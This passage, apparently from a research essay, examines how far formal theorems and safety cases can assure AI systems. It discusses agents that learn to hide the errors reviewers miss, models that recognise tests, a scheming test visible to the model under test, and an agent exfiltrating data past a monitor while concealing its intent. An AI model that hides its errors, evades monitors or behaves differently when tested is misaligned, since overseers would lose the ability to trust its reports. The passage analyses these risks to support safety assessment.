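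The test measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong. Their estimated agreement with each other was only 53% before the discussions and filtering. A reader of the *TASTE* post on LessWrong doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The proposals were also for experiments, so the results provide little direct evidence about choosing definitions for a theorem.

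*IdeaTaste* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a different method. It compared more than 90,000 AI-generated research proposals, based on papers available in 2025, with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. Experts who didn't know which were AI-generated rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. A reviewer who judged by presentation would therefore overrate the AI proposals.

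AI agents do better when they can measure success. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes using them to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour for which benchmarks or automated audits already existed, but cautions that the results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much of alignment research consists of "fuzzy" tasks, which people may systematically misjudge. Deciding what a result implies about a future system is one such task. They call proving a theorem "crisp", because experts can agree on whether it has succeeded. If people misjudge fuzzy tasks, an automated research programme could produce a convincing but false safety assessment, even if none of the AI systems was trying to deceive them.

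Training can make these mistakes harder to find. Suppose an agent's reports contain 100 kinds of error and reviewers notice 90 of them. If training penalises only what the reviewers notice, the agent will learn to avoid the 90 and keep the other ten, and its reports will look flawless. AI systems may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a test for scheming in a file named scheming_test.py, which the model under test can see.

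A checked proof protects against errors in its steps. But agents under pressure to produce good news would still have room for error, mostly in the definitions and in the claim that the theorem applies to the deployed system.

### A theorem inside a safety case

A theorem can support only part of a safety case. Suppose a company wants to show that a coding agent will not send customer data out of its sandbox. A proof could establish that a monitor blocks every forbidden transfer that passes through it. The company must then use a list of network connections and the results of attempts to break out to argue that every route out passes through the monitor. Kang and Kim point out that engineers can check every route if there are few enough to list, but the list still has to match the deployed system.

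Other evidence concerns the agent. Tests can estimate how often it tries to make a forbidden transfer. Evidence from inside the model, such as a classifier trained on its activations, may help show whether it behaves differently because it recognises the tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. It says readers should weigh such a result alongside what is known about the model's awareness of evaluations and the limits of monitoring.

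The evidence is difficult to combine because failures may be correlated. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the list of routes is incomplete and a 1% chance that the agent would use a missing route. If these are independent, the chance of a leak is 0.1%. But an agent able to find a route that the engineers missed may also be able to hide its intentions during tests. In the worst case, the 1% of cases in which the agent would use a missing route all fall within the 10% in which one exists, so the chance of a leak is 1%, ten times higher. Bowkis and colleagues consider such hidden correlations one of the main ways a safety assessment could be misleading, even if every piece of evidence in it were correct.

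*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, March 2026) criticised the safety cases that researchers had sketched for frontier AI. In other industries, engineers start a safety case when they begin to design a system and maintain it until they retire the system. The AI safety cases focus on the decision to deploy, and their main evidence that a finished model is safe is that tests have found nothing wrong. The paper contrasts this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, and test flights are only one part of the argument.

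They also object to weak reasoning within safety cases. One published example links evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, without explaining why the evidence is sufficient. They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made.

Their criticism applies less to theorems about training, because these concern how developers make a system as well as how it performs afterwards. The debate safety case, for example, relies on claims about the training game and on continued training during use. But a theorem could still contribute to paper safety if a developer cited it without recording whether the real training run met its assumptions. The comparison with aviation is also limited, because aircraft engineers can often calculate how a part will fail, while AI developers have no comparable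 theory of how training produces a model's behaviour.

### Which assumptions can people measure?

Developers can measure an assumption if they can observe the kind of case that matters. The table applies this to assumptions from several of the proposed guarantees.

| Assumption | What people can measure | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The checker accepts only valid proofs | Whether independent checkers agree, and how often attackers find bugs | Bugs that nobody has found |
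| The specification covers the harm | Whether people can find harmful behaviour that satisfies it | Harms that nobody has thought of |
| The parts of a system rarely fail | How often each part has failed | Joint failures that have never happened |
| Human judges are rarely wrong | Their error rate on questions with known answers | Their error rate on questions beyond human ability |
| Training has converged | Whether more training or a new opponent changes the rewards | Whether the model is holding back |
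| Real use resembles the tests | How the two differ once people use the system | How use will change later |

Numbers in the middle column can support a finite-time bound if the theorem allows for small errors in its assumptions. For instance, a theorem that tolerates a 2% error rate among judges is useful if the error rate measured in experiments is 1% on the same kind of question.

The right-hand column contains the assumptions that a capable system would be most likely to break. Bowkis and colleagues note that nobody can safely put a powerful AI system where it could do serious harm to see whether it does.

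When measurement can't settle whether an assumption holds, someone can still take responsibility for it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* proposes recording each remaining assumption along with the party responsible for it. For example, a payment company might take responsibility for the claim that its software charges no hidden fees, which would give it a reason to check. This arrangement suits losses that money can repair, but the paper acknowledges that compensation can't undo every harm.
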